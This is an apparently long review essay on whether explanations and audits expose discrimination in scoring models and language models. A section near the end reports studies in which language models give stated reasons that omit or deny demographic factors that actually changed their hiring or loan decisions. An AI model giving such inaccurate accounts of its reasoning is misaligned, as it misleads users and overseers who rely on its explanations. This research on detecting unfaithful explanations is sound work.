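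The chart may also have given some people an excuse for a prejudice they already held. One participant wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". But Goyal and colleagues found no significant relationship between participants' gender and their decisions, although men may have been slightly harsher on women. In the first round, participants who began with more trust in AI made less fair decisions.

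After the first ten applicants, the researchers warned participants that the model had approved women at less than 80% of the rate for men, a common sign of discrimination in American law. They also told some of those using the college model which colleges had mostly women. Among people who had the chart and were told both things, the ratio of women's approvals to men's rose by 0.16. But they were not significantly fairer than people who had seen neither the chart nor the warnings, so the extra information seems mostly to have offset the chart's harm to fairness.

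When people could see that a model used gender, the gap between men and women narrowed in Schoeffer's experiment but widened in Goyal's. One possible reason is that the pronouns highlighted in Schoeffer's experiment obviously have nothing to do with being a professor, while Goyal's chart showed gender beside sensible features such as the size of the loan and the applicant's job. A person looking at the chart could disregard gender and still find reasons to agree with the model. This is a guess, because the experiments also measured fairness differently.

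In Goyal's experiment, people who used the model treated men and women more equally than the model alone did, whether or not they saw explanations. In Schoeffer's, even people who saw no highlights had a much smaller gap than the AI. Both results support having a person check a biased model, but people didn't need to understand the model to reduce its disparity.

### Feeling that a system is fair

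Much of the research on explanations and fairness measures whether a system seems fair, which is easier to study than whether people can tell that it isn't. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, did some of both. They asked more than 160 people on Mechanical Turk to judge a model that predicted reoffending from the COMPAS data and used race as a feature. For some participants, they first adjusted the data to reduce racial bias. This brought the weight on race from 0.177 to −0.036, close to zero, and left accuracy at about 67%. They compared four styles of explanation:

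- how much each feature counted in the model
- statistics about people in different categories
- which changes to a person's details would have changed the prediction
- how many similar past cases supported the prediction

The first two styles describe the model as a whole, and the others are meant to justify a particular decision. Dodge and colleagues had found 23 defendants in the original data whose prediction would change if their race did. Readers can see this directly in an explanation based on changed details, but with a general description of the model they have to work out that the defendant is close enough to the cutoff for race to matter.

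According to Goyal and colleagues' summary of the results, explanations of particular decisions were better at exposing unequal treatment between cases, while general descriptions made people more confident that they understood the model and more likely to think it fair. An institution might therefore choose general descriptions if it wanted to reassure people rather than help them find problems. Dodge and colleagues also found that people's existing views about algorithms and fairness influenced how they reacted to each style of explanation.

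Other experiments show that perceptions can easily change while the decisions stay the same. *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy* (Mok, Nanda and Anderson, 2023) found that people judged risk assessments differently depending on whether a human or an algorithm had supposedly made them, even when the assessments were equally accurate and biased. *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) studied 4,250 people's reactions to three kinds of public decision and found that giving reasons made the decisions seem fairer. Schoeffer and colleagues cite a study in which explanations that revealed nothing about an AI system produced about as much trust as real ones.

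People's perceptions of fairness also depend on which part of the process they are judging. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision Making*, 267 people considered a loan application. Explanations made them more satisfied with the information they received, and a chance to contest the decision made the process seem fairer. There was no evidence that human oversight made a difference.

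In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Academic Performance Prediction*, Lünich and Keller (2024) examined how the simplicity and accuracy of a decision tree affect people's understanding of its reasons and their sense that it is fair. Experiments like this can show whether students would accept a short tree, but a student could consider the tree fair even if it underrates them. Someone who sees only their own result is unlikely to detect a disparity between groups, however clear the explanation.

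### When people overrule a score

Research on discretion provides the strongest evidence that human judgement can bring bias back into an algorithmic decision. In a 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, online participants who saw a risk score predicted defendants' risk less accurately than the score alone did. Seeing the score also tended to raise their predictions for Black defendants and lower them for white defendants.

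Alex Albright studied judges in Kentucky, where a 2011 law required them to consider a risk score when setting bail. The law made release without money bail the default for people with low or moderate scores, but judges could override it. Judges overrode this default more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants.

Neither result shows that an interpretable score is worse than one nobody can understand. A judge can overrule a neural network as easily as a scorecard, and the Kentucky law gave judges discretion whether or not they knew how the score worked. To show that interpretability is at fault, a study would need to compare judges who understood a score with judges who received the same score but didn't understand it. Albright's study does show that a fair score can still lead to unfair decisions if officials apply it differently to different groups.

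The Kentucky judges also had experience and responsibilities that most experimental participants lack. Schoeffer's and Goyal's experiments used paid volunteers, who made 14 or 20 decisions about strangers that had no effect on those strangers. A loan officer might recognise a proxy that the volunteers missed. Doctors knew enough about asthma to doubt the pneumonia model, and some clinicians knew enough about childbirth to question the calculator's use of race. But professionals may be more confident in their mistaken beliefs, and may have reasons to prefer one answer, as a hospital worried about complications might.

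The AI in Schoeffer's experiment was also wrong about six of 14 people. Professionals who use a more accurate tool for months might stop looking for its mistakes, or they might learn where it usually fails. A 15-minute experiment can't show which is more likely.

The explanations were limited too. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Dodge, Schoeffer and Goyal all used linear or logistic regression, and their participants saw fixed displays such as formulas, charts or highlighted words. Participants could accept or reject a prediction, but they couldn't change the model. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about what happens when a manager removes an unfamiliar variable before a scorecard goes into use, or when a language model defends its advice in conversation. In a conversation, a person could ask about a suspicious feature but might get a persuasive answer.

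## Tests of whether explanations reveal discrimination

A lender that keeps its complex model and attaches a post-hoc explanation to each decision doesn't have to discard any information. This compromise can protect people from discrimination only if the explanation describes the model correctly and also lets a reader tell whether the model disadvantages a group, which even a correct explanation may not do.

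### A proxy in a feature-importance chart

A feature-importance explanation gives each feature a number for how far it moved a person's score above or below the average. The popular SHAP method borrows a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It starts from the average score, reveals the person's features one at a time, and records how much the expected score changes at each step. A feature's importance is its average change over every possible order. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* gives the formula for feature *j* as

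*φⱼ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* and *j*) − *v*(*S*) ].

Here *n* is the number of features, *S* is a set of features already revealed, and *v*(*S*) is a person's expected score given only those features. The sum is over every set *S* that excludes *j*.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 white and 100 Black applicants live in two districts. The North has 80 of the white applicants and 20 of the Black applicants, and the South has the rest. In each district, half of each group has missed a payment. The lender's file records race, but its model ignores it:

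score = 60 + 20 (if the person lives in the North) + 10 (if the person has never missed a payment).

The lender approves scores of 75 or more, so it approves everyone in the North and nobody in the South. That amounts to 80% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants. A Black applicant from the South who has never missed a payment scores 70, which is 5 points below the average of 75. There are two common ways to explain this gap.

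| Feature | Treating features as unrelated | Allowing for links between features |
|---|---|---|
| District | −10 | −7 |
| No missed payments | +5 | +5 |
| Race | 0 | −3 |
| Total | −5 | −5 |

The values in the first column are calculated as if knowing one feature tells you nothing about the others. Race then never changes the expected score, so it gets zero for all 200 applicants. The second column uses the average score of people who share the known features. Most Black applicants live in the South, so learning that someone is Black lowers their expected score from 75 to 69. Once the district is known, learning their race doesn't change the expected score. Race comes before district in half of the orders, so it gets half of −6, or −3.

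Both columns are correct calculations about the same model, and the zero correctly reflects that the model doesn't use race. But district accounts for the whole 60-point gap in approval rates, and neither column shows that gap or whether living in the South really predicts default. An examiner could expose the problem by averaging the district's contribution for each race, which in the first column gives +6 for white applicants and −6 for Black applicants. But anyone with the data to do that could simply compare approval rates.

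A reader who knows the area might still become suspicious of the district. Proxies are harder to spot when hundreds of variables each contribute a little, and most participants in Goyal's loan experiment missed the proxy even when there was only one. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess propose targeted explanations for regulators, which avoid this problem by picking out the variables that best predict group membership, but this again requires data on groups.

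Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, object to the whole compromise, arguing that post-hoc explanations are not unique, may not give the actual reasons for a decision, and come only after the fact. The two columns illustrate the first complaint fairly well. Babic and Cohen would rather institutions choose openly between a model people can follow and one that may be more accurate. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* adds that people can manipulate post-hoc explanations.

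### Which groups get accurate explanations

Explanations can also be accurate for one group and misleading for another. In *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022), Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues imagine a diagnostic model that wrongly relies on things like the name of the hospital. If its explanations reveal this for men but list plausible symptoms for women, doctors will overrule its mistakes about men but accept those about women.

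Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured such differences on four datasets. They trained neural networks and logistic regressions, then explained them with simpler models that imitate their answers. Fidelity is how often the simpler model gives the same answer as the original. This table shows how many percentage points fidelity for the worst-served group fell below the average when they used LIME, which fits a small linear model around each person.

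| Prediction | Groups | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | Sex | 0.8 | 6.9 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race | 2.0 | 21.4 |
| Death in intensive care | Sex | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Reoffending | Race | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The large gaps all involved neural networks, the models that most need explaining. But on two of the four datasets even the networks had gaps below 1 point, and the group with the worst explanations wasn't always a minority. For methods that explain one person at a time, using fewer features in the explanation tended to widen the gaps. SHAP reproduced the original model perfectly with all the features, but not with a subset. It seems that simplifying an explanation can lose information about particular groups, as simplifying a model can.

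Low fidelity doesn't necessarily hide a disparity. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that

(gap in the imitation) − (gap in the model) = (average error for one group) − (average error for the other),

where a gap is the difference in average output between the groups, and an error is the imitation's output minus the model's. Suppose an imitation of the lender's model approves 70% of white applicants and 35% of Black applicants. Its average errors are −10 and +15 points, so it shows a gap of 35 points when the real one is 60. But if it wrongly approved ten people and wrongly rejected ten in each group, it would be wrong about a fifth of applicants and still show the right gap. In the experiments, groups' average errors typically differed by 2 points or less, and never by more than about 5. The explanations were therefore better at conveying the size of a disparity than the 21-point figure suggests.

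Balagopalan and colleagues also tried making the models themselves fairer. For bar exam predictions, this cut the average difference in fidelity between racial groups from 7.4 points to 0.8, with a small decision tree as the explanation. However, the fairer network predicted that over 99% of students would pass, which makes it easy to imitate.

Dai and colleagues looked at more aspects of quality, including whether similar people get similar explanations and how many features an explanation uses. They found significant differences between groups in 30 of 162 combinations of dataset, model, method and measure. Chance alone would produce about eight if the tests were independent. Explanations that use more features for one group aren't necessarily faulty, since the model may rely on more information about that group.

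In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) tested six methods that score how much each word contributed to a language model's answer. They compared the explanations for texts about men with those for texts about women, often using pairs that differed only in words like "he" and "she". Explanation quality differed significantly by gender in 72.4% of 5,040 runs. In 54.8%, the difference was also at least a fifth of a standard deviation, which researchers usually call a small effect.

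These percentages probably overstate the problem for ordinary uses. In 58% of the runs, the model's task was to identify the gender in a sentence, so the gendered words were the answer. On COMPAS records rewritten as text, two standard measures of whether an explanation reflects the model showed significant differences in 63% of runs, but two measures that Dhaini and colleagues consider more accurate did so in less than 40%. Explanations were sometimes better for men and sometimes for women. The largest model had about 355 million parameters, far fewer than current chatbots have.

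Dhaini and colleagues also trained two models from scratch on sentences balanced by gender, and most of the differences remained. This is reasonable evidence that biased training data isn't the only cause.

### Explanations before and after reducing a disparity

If feature rankings revealed discrimination, they should look different once engineers had removed much of it. Anderson and Visweswaran (2025), in *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, compared rankings before and after training models to have similar error rates for Black people and everyone else. They used two clinical datasets, on urinary infections in young children and bleeding in patients taking blood thinners, plus the COMPAS data. They ranked the features by SHAP importance and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation,

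*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the number of places a feature moved and *n* is the number of features. Identical rankings give 1.

| Model | Urinary infection (7 features) | Reoffending (9 features) | Bleeding (210 features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Random forest | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Boosted trees | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Neural network | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.91 |

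With seven features, a correlation of 0.96 means that two neighbouring features swapped places in the ranking. The neural network's ranking for urinary infections changed much more, but that network had become almost useless. It detected 53% of infections before the correction and about 1% afterwards.

Anderson and Visweswaran conclude that reducing bias can significantly alter feature rankings, especially in complex models, but their significance test doesn't support this. They tested whether the rankings before and after bias reduction were unrelated, and treated a failure to rule that out as proof of a change. With only seven features, a strict test can fail to rule it out even when the rankings are very similar, and they marked one correlation of 0.93 as a significant difference. The correlations do suggest that complex models' rankings changed more on the two smaller sets of features.

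A model that has changed should get a different ranking, so a changed ranking is also not a flaw in the explanation. The logistic regression for reoffending is more worrying, because its ranking hardly changed after the correction. Before the correction, all four reoffending models had error-rate gaps of 31 to 40 points between the groups, and afterwards the gaps were 3 to 7 points. Someone comparing the logistic regression's two rankings would have had little reason to think that the uncorrected model was far more unequal than the corrected one.

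### Simple rules for some people and a complex model for the rest

Hybrid models, which use readable rules for some cases and a complex model for the rest, avoid post-hoc explanations for the people the rules cover. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* gives an example trained on the COMPAS data, which checks these rules in order:

1. If the person has no prior crimes and is 30 or older, predict no reoffending.
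2. If the person has more than five prior crimes and is aged 24 to 30, predict reoffending.
3. If the person has one to three prior crimes and is 30 or older, predict no reoffending.
4. Otherwise, use a random forest.

Nobody under 24 gets a decision from the readable rules. Something similar can happen between racial groups even if the model doesn't mention race, since ages and criminal records differ between them. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* calculates the share of each group covered by the rules and measures the gap in coverage as the highest share minus the lowest. The gap tended to be largest when the rules decided between a quarter and three-quarters of cases, the range in which a hybrid model is most useful.

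Whether a person gets a readable decision can also depend on chance. The researchers retrained each version 1,000 times on resampled data and kept the models with nearly the best accuracy. Many people got a readable decision from some of these models but not from others. A defendant might therefore be unable to see the reason for a decision only because the developer happened to pick one model over another that was about as accurate.

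To equalise coverage, the researchers modified two of the methods to reject any set of rules whose coverage differed between groups by more than 5 points during training. On the COMPAS data, accuracy barely changed and the lists of rules grew only slightly. In some cases the predictions also became fairer. For one method, among the models that used the rules most, tightening the limit from 25 points to 5 reduced the average gap in selection rates between men and women from about 22 points to 16. But the limit did not reduce the role of chance in which individuals got readable decisions.

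### Do language models give their real reasons?

Nobody can turn a large language model into a short scorecard and keep its abilities, but users can ask it for its reasons, and many models write out their reasoning step by step before answering. Unlike a SHAP chart, this text is easy to read and can address the particular case. However, the model generates it in much the same way as any other text, so it may not describe what produced the answer.

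*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues gave models questions designed to bring out stereotypes. The models often gave a stereotyped answer and justified it without mentioning the feature that had influenced them.

In an example inspired by that work, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job, with a sentence about each person's strengths. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. They then swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else. If the stated reasons had been the real ones, the model should have kept choosing the 26-year-old, who was now a man. Instead it chose the 54-year-old woman 70% of the time. In its explanations, the model cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

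Matton and colleagues measured this across many questions by using another language model to change one fact at a time. For each fact, they estimated how much changing it shifted the answers and how often the explanations implied that it mattered. Their measure of faithfulness is the correlation between the two. On questions about social bias, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave explanations that left out some of the influences on their answers. On medical questions, their explanations were sometimes misleading about which evidence had affected their answers.

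Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, searched for unmentioned factors without deciding in advance which ones to look for. A language model read a few job, loan or college applications and suggested facts that might sway a decision. The researchers then created pairs of applications that differed in one of those facts and gave them to seven models. A fact counted as an unmentioned influence if it passed two tests:

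- It changed significantly more decisions in one direction than in the other.
- The model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

Every model was influenced by at least one factor that its explanations did not mention. These factors included gender, ethnicity, religion, Spanish ability and how formally an applicant wrote. The effects were small, shifting acceptance rates by 1.5 to 6 percentage points, and the unmentioned effects of gender and race favoured women and minorities. In one pair of loan applications, adding a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The model's explanations described the same debt-to-income ratio as a serious obstacle in one case and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Across 2,500 applications, belonging to a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points, but the explanations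 cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

The method seems to work fairly well. When the researchers instructed a model to apply a bias without mentioning it in its reasoning, the method caught the bias in 34 of 40 cases. However, it can find only factors that the first language model suggests, and the researchers tested models that are no longer the newest.

On loan decisions, a model trained to reason at length cited about 97% of the suggested factors often enough for the researchers to exclude them. A related model without that training cited nearly the same share and had just as many unmentioned influences, so this kind of training didn't seem to make the stated reasons more complete.

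A model can also mention a factor but misreport whether it affected the decision. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. On loans, Grok sometimes called demographic details "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Arcuschin and colleagues count such a dismissal as a mention, so a model that brings up an applicant's race and denies using it could pass their test even if race affected its decision.

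Veldanda studied whether language models give equally good reasons to different groups. Five models justified decisions already fixed by the prompt, for pairs of people who differed only in a demographic detail, usually signalled by a name. The paper reports significant disparities on all eight of its measures, but it tested only whether the average size of the difference, regardless of which group did better, was above zero. Almost any variation in wording would pass that test. When Veldanda took direction into account, only four of 25 differences were significant. Women got explanations about 17 words longer than men's, and Muslims got fewer distinct reasons than Christians. Comparing pairs of names from the same group would have shown how much the models' wording varies when the group stays the same.

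## Audits that test behaviour instead of asking for reasons

A behavioural audit judges a system by its outputs on chosen or real cases, so it doesn't need the system to explain its reasons. Arcuschin and colleagues detected religion's influence on a language model's loan decisions this way, by changing applications and comparing the answers.

Sendhil Mullainathan thinks regulators should rely on such audits instead of demanding algorithms that people can understand. In a talk published by Chicago Booth, his business school, he said that "you don't need the auditor as a person to understand the algorithm". He compared this to drug regulation, where officials have to know how to run a good trial but needn't know much about how each drug works. He would give regulators the algorithm, so that they can run a million résumés through it, and the data its designers trained it on.

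### Changing only the group

The simplest behavioural audit is a paired test, which has four steps:

1. Collect realistic cases, such as résumés.
2. Make two copies of each that differ only in a signal of group membership, usually the name.
3. Run both copies through the system.
4. Count the pairs in which only the first group's copy succeeds (*b*) and the pairs in which only the second group's copy succeeds (*c*).

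The gap in success rates is (*b* − *c*) divided by the number of pairs. Since the copies are otherwise identical, a consistent gap must come from the name.

Small gaps take a lot of cases to detect. Suppose a model accepts 50% of one group and 52% of another, and an auditor compares separate samples of real applicants. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap, using a test that would wrongly report a gap 5% of the time if there were none. The number of cases needed from each group is

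*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two acceptance rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. This gives 7.84 × 0.4996 / 0.0004, or about 9,800 cases per group. With 500 per group, the auditor would miss the gap about nine times in ten, so a small audit that finds no significant difference is hardly evidence of fairness.

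Pairing reduces the number needed, because two copies of the same résumé usually get the same answer and most of the random variation cancels out. If 6% of pairs get different answers, about 1,200 pairs are enough to detect the same 2-point gap.

But a paired test detects only the effect of the signal it changes. The invented lender that approves people by district would pass, because changing an applicant's race never changes its decision. Yet it approves 80% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants.

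### Comparing people with the same score

Another kind of audit follows real people. The auditor groups them by the score they received, finds out what happened to them, and checks whether the outcomes were similar across groups. If *R* is the score and *Y* is the outcome, the check is whether

average *Y* for Black people with score *R* = average *Y* for white people with score *R*.

An audit can compare the outcomes of different groups at the same score, since an institution treats people with the same score alike. If one group is sicker at that score, the score understates that group's need. This check can catch harm caused by proxies, because the people it compares differ in all the ways that real groups differ. Wang and colleagues used it on their Kentucky scorecard, with convictions as the outcome.

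*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) used this design on a commercial algorithm that helps American health systems choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year. The study covered 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of risk for its programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who decided whether the programme would help.

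At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anaemia than white patients with the same score.

To find out how many places were affected, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of those automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The second figure is better read as a benchmark, because the simulation used patients' actual health during the year, which no algorithm could have fully predicted. People often quote it as if a corrected algorithm had achieved it.

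This happened because the developers wanted to find sick patients but trained the algorithm to predict medical spending. The algorithm passed the same check when judged by spending. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, spending averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, spending was $1,801 a year lower for Black patients, so any algorithm that predicted spending accurately would understate how ill they were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including trouble getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors.

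The researchers then trained three models of their own in the same way, changing only the label. None of the models used race. This table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Label | Share of all spending | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
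| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from spending to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The models differed much less in how well they found expensive or sick patients overall, so someone comparing only that might have seen little reason to prefer one label to another.

Doctors corrected very little of this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random within each score band, enrolling the same proportion of each band as doctors did. It would have been 26.9% if doctors had instead picked the patients in each band who were predicted to be sickest.

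When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the inputs and the training process but changed the label to an index of health and spending. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Mullainathan, one of the researchers, said in his talk that he expected the repair to reach 50 million people by the end of that year.

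The researchers needed the algorithm's scores, inputs and label, along with separate records of patients' health, but not an explanation of how it weighed its hundreds of insurance codes. Disclosing the label is a form of transparency, but it takes one sentence and doesn't require a simple model. A short scorecard trained to predict spending would have had the same fault. A paired test would have missed the algorithm's fault because the algorithm did not use race.

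### Rebuilding the model from stored records

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, want to make this kind of investigation routine. Their proposal starts by separating two algorithms that people tend to confuse. The screener scores applicants. The trainer uses past cases to produce the screener. People choose the outcome the trainer should predict, the inputs it may consider, and the data and procedure it uses, and these choices largely determine what the screener does. If firms had to store all of this, an auditor could run several experiments:

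- Retrain with another outcome the firm recorded, such as sales instead of attendance, and see how the disparity changes.
- Retrain with inputs that similar firms collect but this one doesn't.
- Compare the training sample with everyone who applied or worked there.
- Retrain from the firm's own data and see whether the result predicts much better than the firm's screener. If so, the firm was careless or had hidden something in the model.
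- Feed the trainer simulated data in which Black applicants are more productive. If the resulting screener still favours white applicants, something is wrong with the trainer.

Records of the firm's other decisions can help too. A firm that says it predicts punctuality because punctuality matters most will have trouble defending that reason if it has never considered punctuality when promoting employees.

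Kleinberg and colleagues also give a formula for splitting a disparity into its sources. Let *D* stand for the advantaged group's average minus the disadvantaged group's. Then

*D*(scores) = *D*(true productivity) + [*D*(chosen outcome) − *D*(true productivity)] + [*D*(best prediction from chosen inputs) − *D*(chosen outcome)] + [*D*(scores) − *D*(best prediction from chosen inputs)].

For example, a data-entry firm might measure productivity by hours at the desk, although women on average have more to do at home and may work fewer hours without being less productive per hour. Suppose men score 8 points higher than women, while the true gap in productivity is 2 points, the gap in hours is 5 and the gap in the best prediction of hours is 7. The choice of outcome then added 3 points, the inputs added 2 and poor training added 1. The arithmetic always works, but nobody observes true productivity.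 An auditor can estimate how much a different outcome would change the gap, but still has to argue about which outcome is closer to the truth.

Reruns can also show how a ban on using race affects who is admitted. Kleinberg and colleagues used survey data on 4,274 white and 469 Black American students to simulate college admissions. They compared three models, holding the share of admitted students with weak college grades at 14%. Black students made up 7% of those admitted when the model excluded race, 11% when the researchers first adjusted every input to have the same average for both races, and 19% when the model included race. High school results predicted college grades differently for Black and white students, and only a model that included race could account for this. The sample of Black students is small, but the result is in the direction expected from Kleinberg and Mullainathan's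 theorem.

The searches for fairer credit models are reruns of this sort. The method works only if the firm keeps a fixed trainer, screener and dataset. Search engines and advertising systems retrain constantly and may not save what an auditor would need, though Kleinberg and colleagues point out that American financial firms already have to keep records of an enormous number of transactions. The method works even less well for an employer that screens applicants with a commercial language model. The employer has no access to the training data, and the developer did not train the model to predict job performance, so paired tests are often the only option left.

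### Language models that screen job applicants

The paired test comes from field experiments on employers. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, and those with distinctively white names received about 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. In a larger experiment, Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 big American companies and found a gap in callback rates of 1.6 percentage points.

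Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted the larger experiment to 14 language models. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of applicants for each, or 24,024 pairs in all. The two applicants in a pair were identical except for their names. Each model acted as a hiring manager and answered yes or no to one applicant at a time. They also compared men with women in twice as many pairs. The table shows the gaps for five of the models, in percentage points.

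| Model | White callback rate minus Black | Men's callback rate minus women's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 | 1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |

GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, favoured white applicants and men. Only the white applicant got a callback in 953 pairs, and only the Black applicant did in 443. Gao and colleagues tested whether such a difference could be chance using

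(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*),

which comes to about 186. Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white applicants, and nine significantly favoured Black ones, by up to 3.01 points. Two of those nine results, including Gemini's, don't hold up after a correction for testing many models. Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations and suggest that developers' efforts to align their models with human values caused it. That is plausible, but they tested only one model from before 2024 and didn't test the explanation.

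Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether an audit's result depends on the form of the question. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that the same models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran sent five recent models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, using 12 basic applications in each field and varying the names. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four applicants.

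None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Without the correction, about two would have looked significant by chance. In hiring, Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher than white applicants', about half the advantage in the charity study. The two groups' shortlisting rates differed by only 0.2 percentage points.

Vohra and Ravikiran also tested what their audit could detect, which few audits do. They added gaps of known size to the triage rankings and tried to recover them. They measured a gap of 0.50 positions as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, though the smaller estimate could have been due to chance. For hiring, they ran enough extra rankings to rule out a penalty against Black applicants as large as the biggest one in the charity study. They couldn't rule out a penalty that large for lending or triage.

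Their results show how easily an audit can go wrong:

- Applicants listed first moved up by 0.11 positions on average, an effect at least comparable to any effect of race or gender in the rankings.
- When four applications were identical apart from the names, the models always ranked them equal. But they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby, so the ties are not evidence about race.
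- Rewording the instructions at first seemed to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points. Vohra and Ravikiran then noticed that the Black names in that sample happened to be on weaker applications. Once both groups had the same applications, the difference was 0.01.

Other audits differ on which groups models favour. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) lists one in which models gave worse advice to people whose names suggested they were women or from racial minorities, and another, with 750,000 prompts, in which names that sounded white and female did best. The studies used different models, names and questions, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. But an employer can't safely use an audit of one model to judge another, or an audit of ratings to judge rankings.

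A paired test also doesn't measure whether a model picks good candidates, so a model that rejected everyone would pass. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compared several language models with a specialised hiring model on accuracy and bias, and concluded that a well-designed model can do well on both.

### Realistic details and a change inside the model

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that an audit can miss a bias because its test cases are too simple. They first used a standard test in which a model reads a résumé and decides whether to interview the applicant, always with an instruction not to discriminate. As in earlier studies, race and gender made little difference to the results.

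They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap between Black and white applicants' interview rates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points for Mistral Small, an open model whose internals anyone can inspect. It reached 6 to 9 points for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Asking these commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. The largest gaps in the study were about 12 points. They always favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men, so an audit that looked only for harm to minorities would have missed them.

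Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's race or gender, and the model's stated reasoning never mentioned either. Removing names might not reduce the bias much, because the models also favoured applicants who belonged to an alumni group from a historically Black college.

The researchers then changed four open models internally. As a language model reads, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, and some patterns in those numbers track particular concepts. To find the pattern for race, Karvonen and Marks ran the model on short descriptions of people, averaged the numbers for Black people and for white people, and took the difference. This gives a direction, *u*. They also calculated the midpoint between the two groups along that direction, *b*. While the model read a real résumé, they replaced each list of numbers *v*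 with

*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*,

where *v*·*u* measures how far *v* points along the direction. Suppose the average is 2 for one group and 4 for the other. The change sets everyone to 3 and leaves the rest of the list alone. They did the same for gender.

This usually reduced the gaps to under 1 percentage point, and always to under 2.5. It also worked when an applicant's college was the only hint of their race, although the researchers had found the direction using different texts. Two models lost less than half a point on a test of general knowledge, while the two versions of Gemma 3 lost 1.1 and 3.7 points.

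This kind of interpretability didn't require simplifying the models, which kept all their inputs and nearly all their complexity. The researchers could change a model by understanding one small part of it, without following a whole decision or believing the model's account of it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's objection to simple rules therefore doesn't apply to this method. But the researchers needed one behavioural test to discover the bias and another to check that the change had worked, so interpretability and behavioural testing complement each other.

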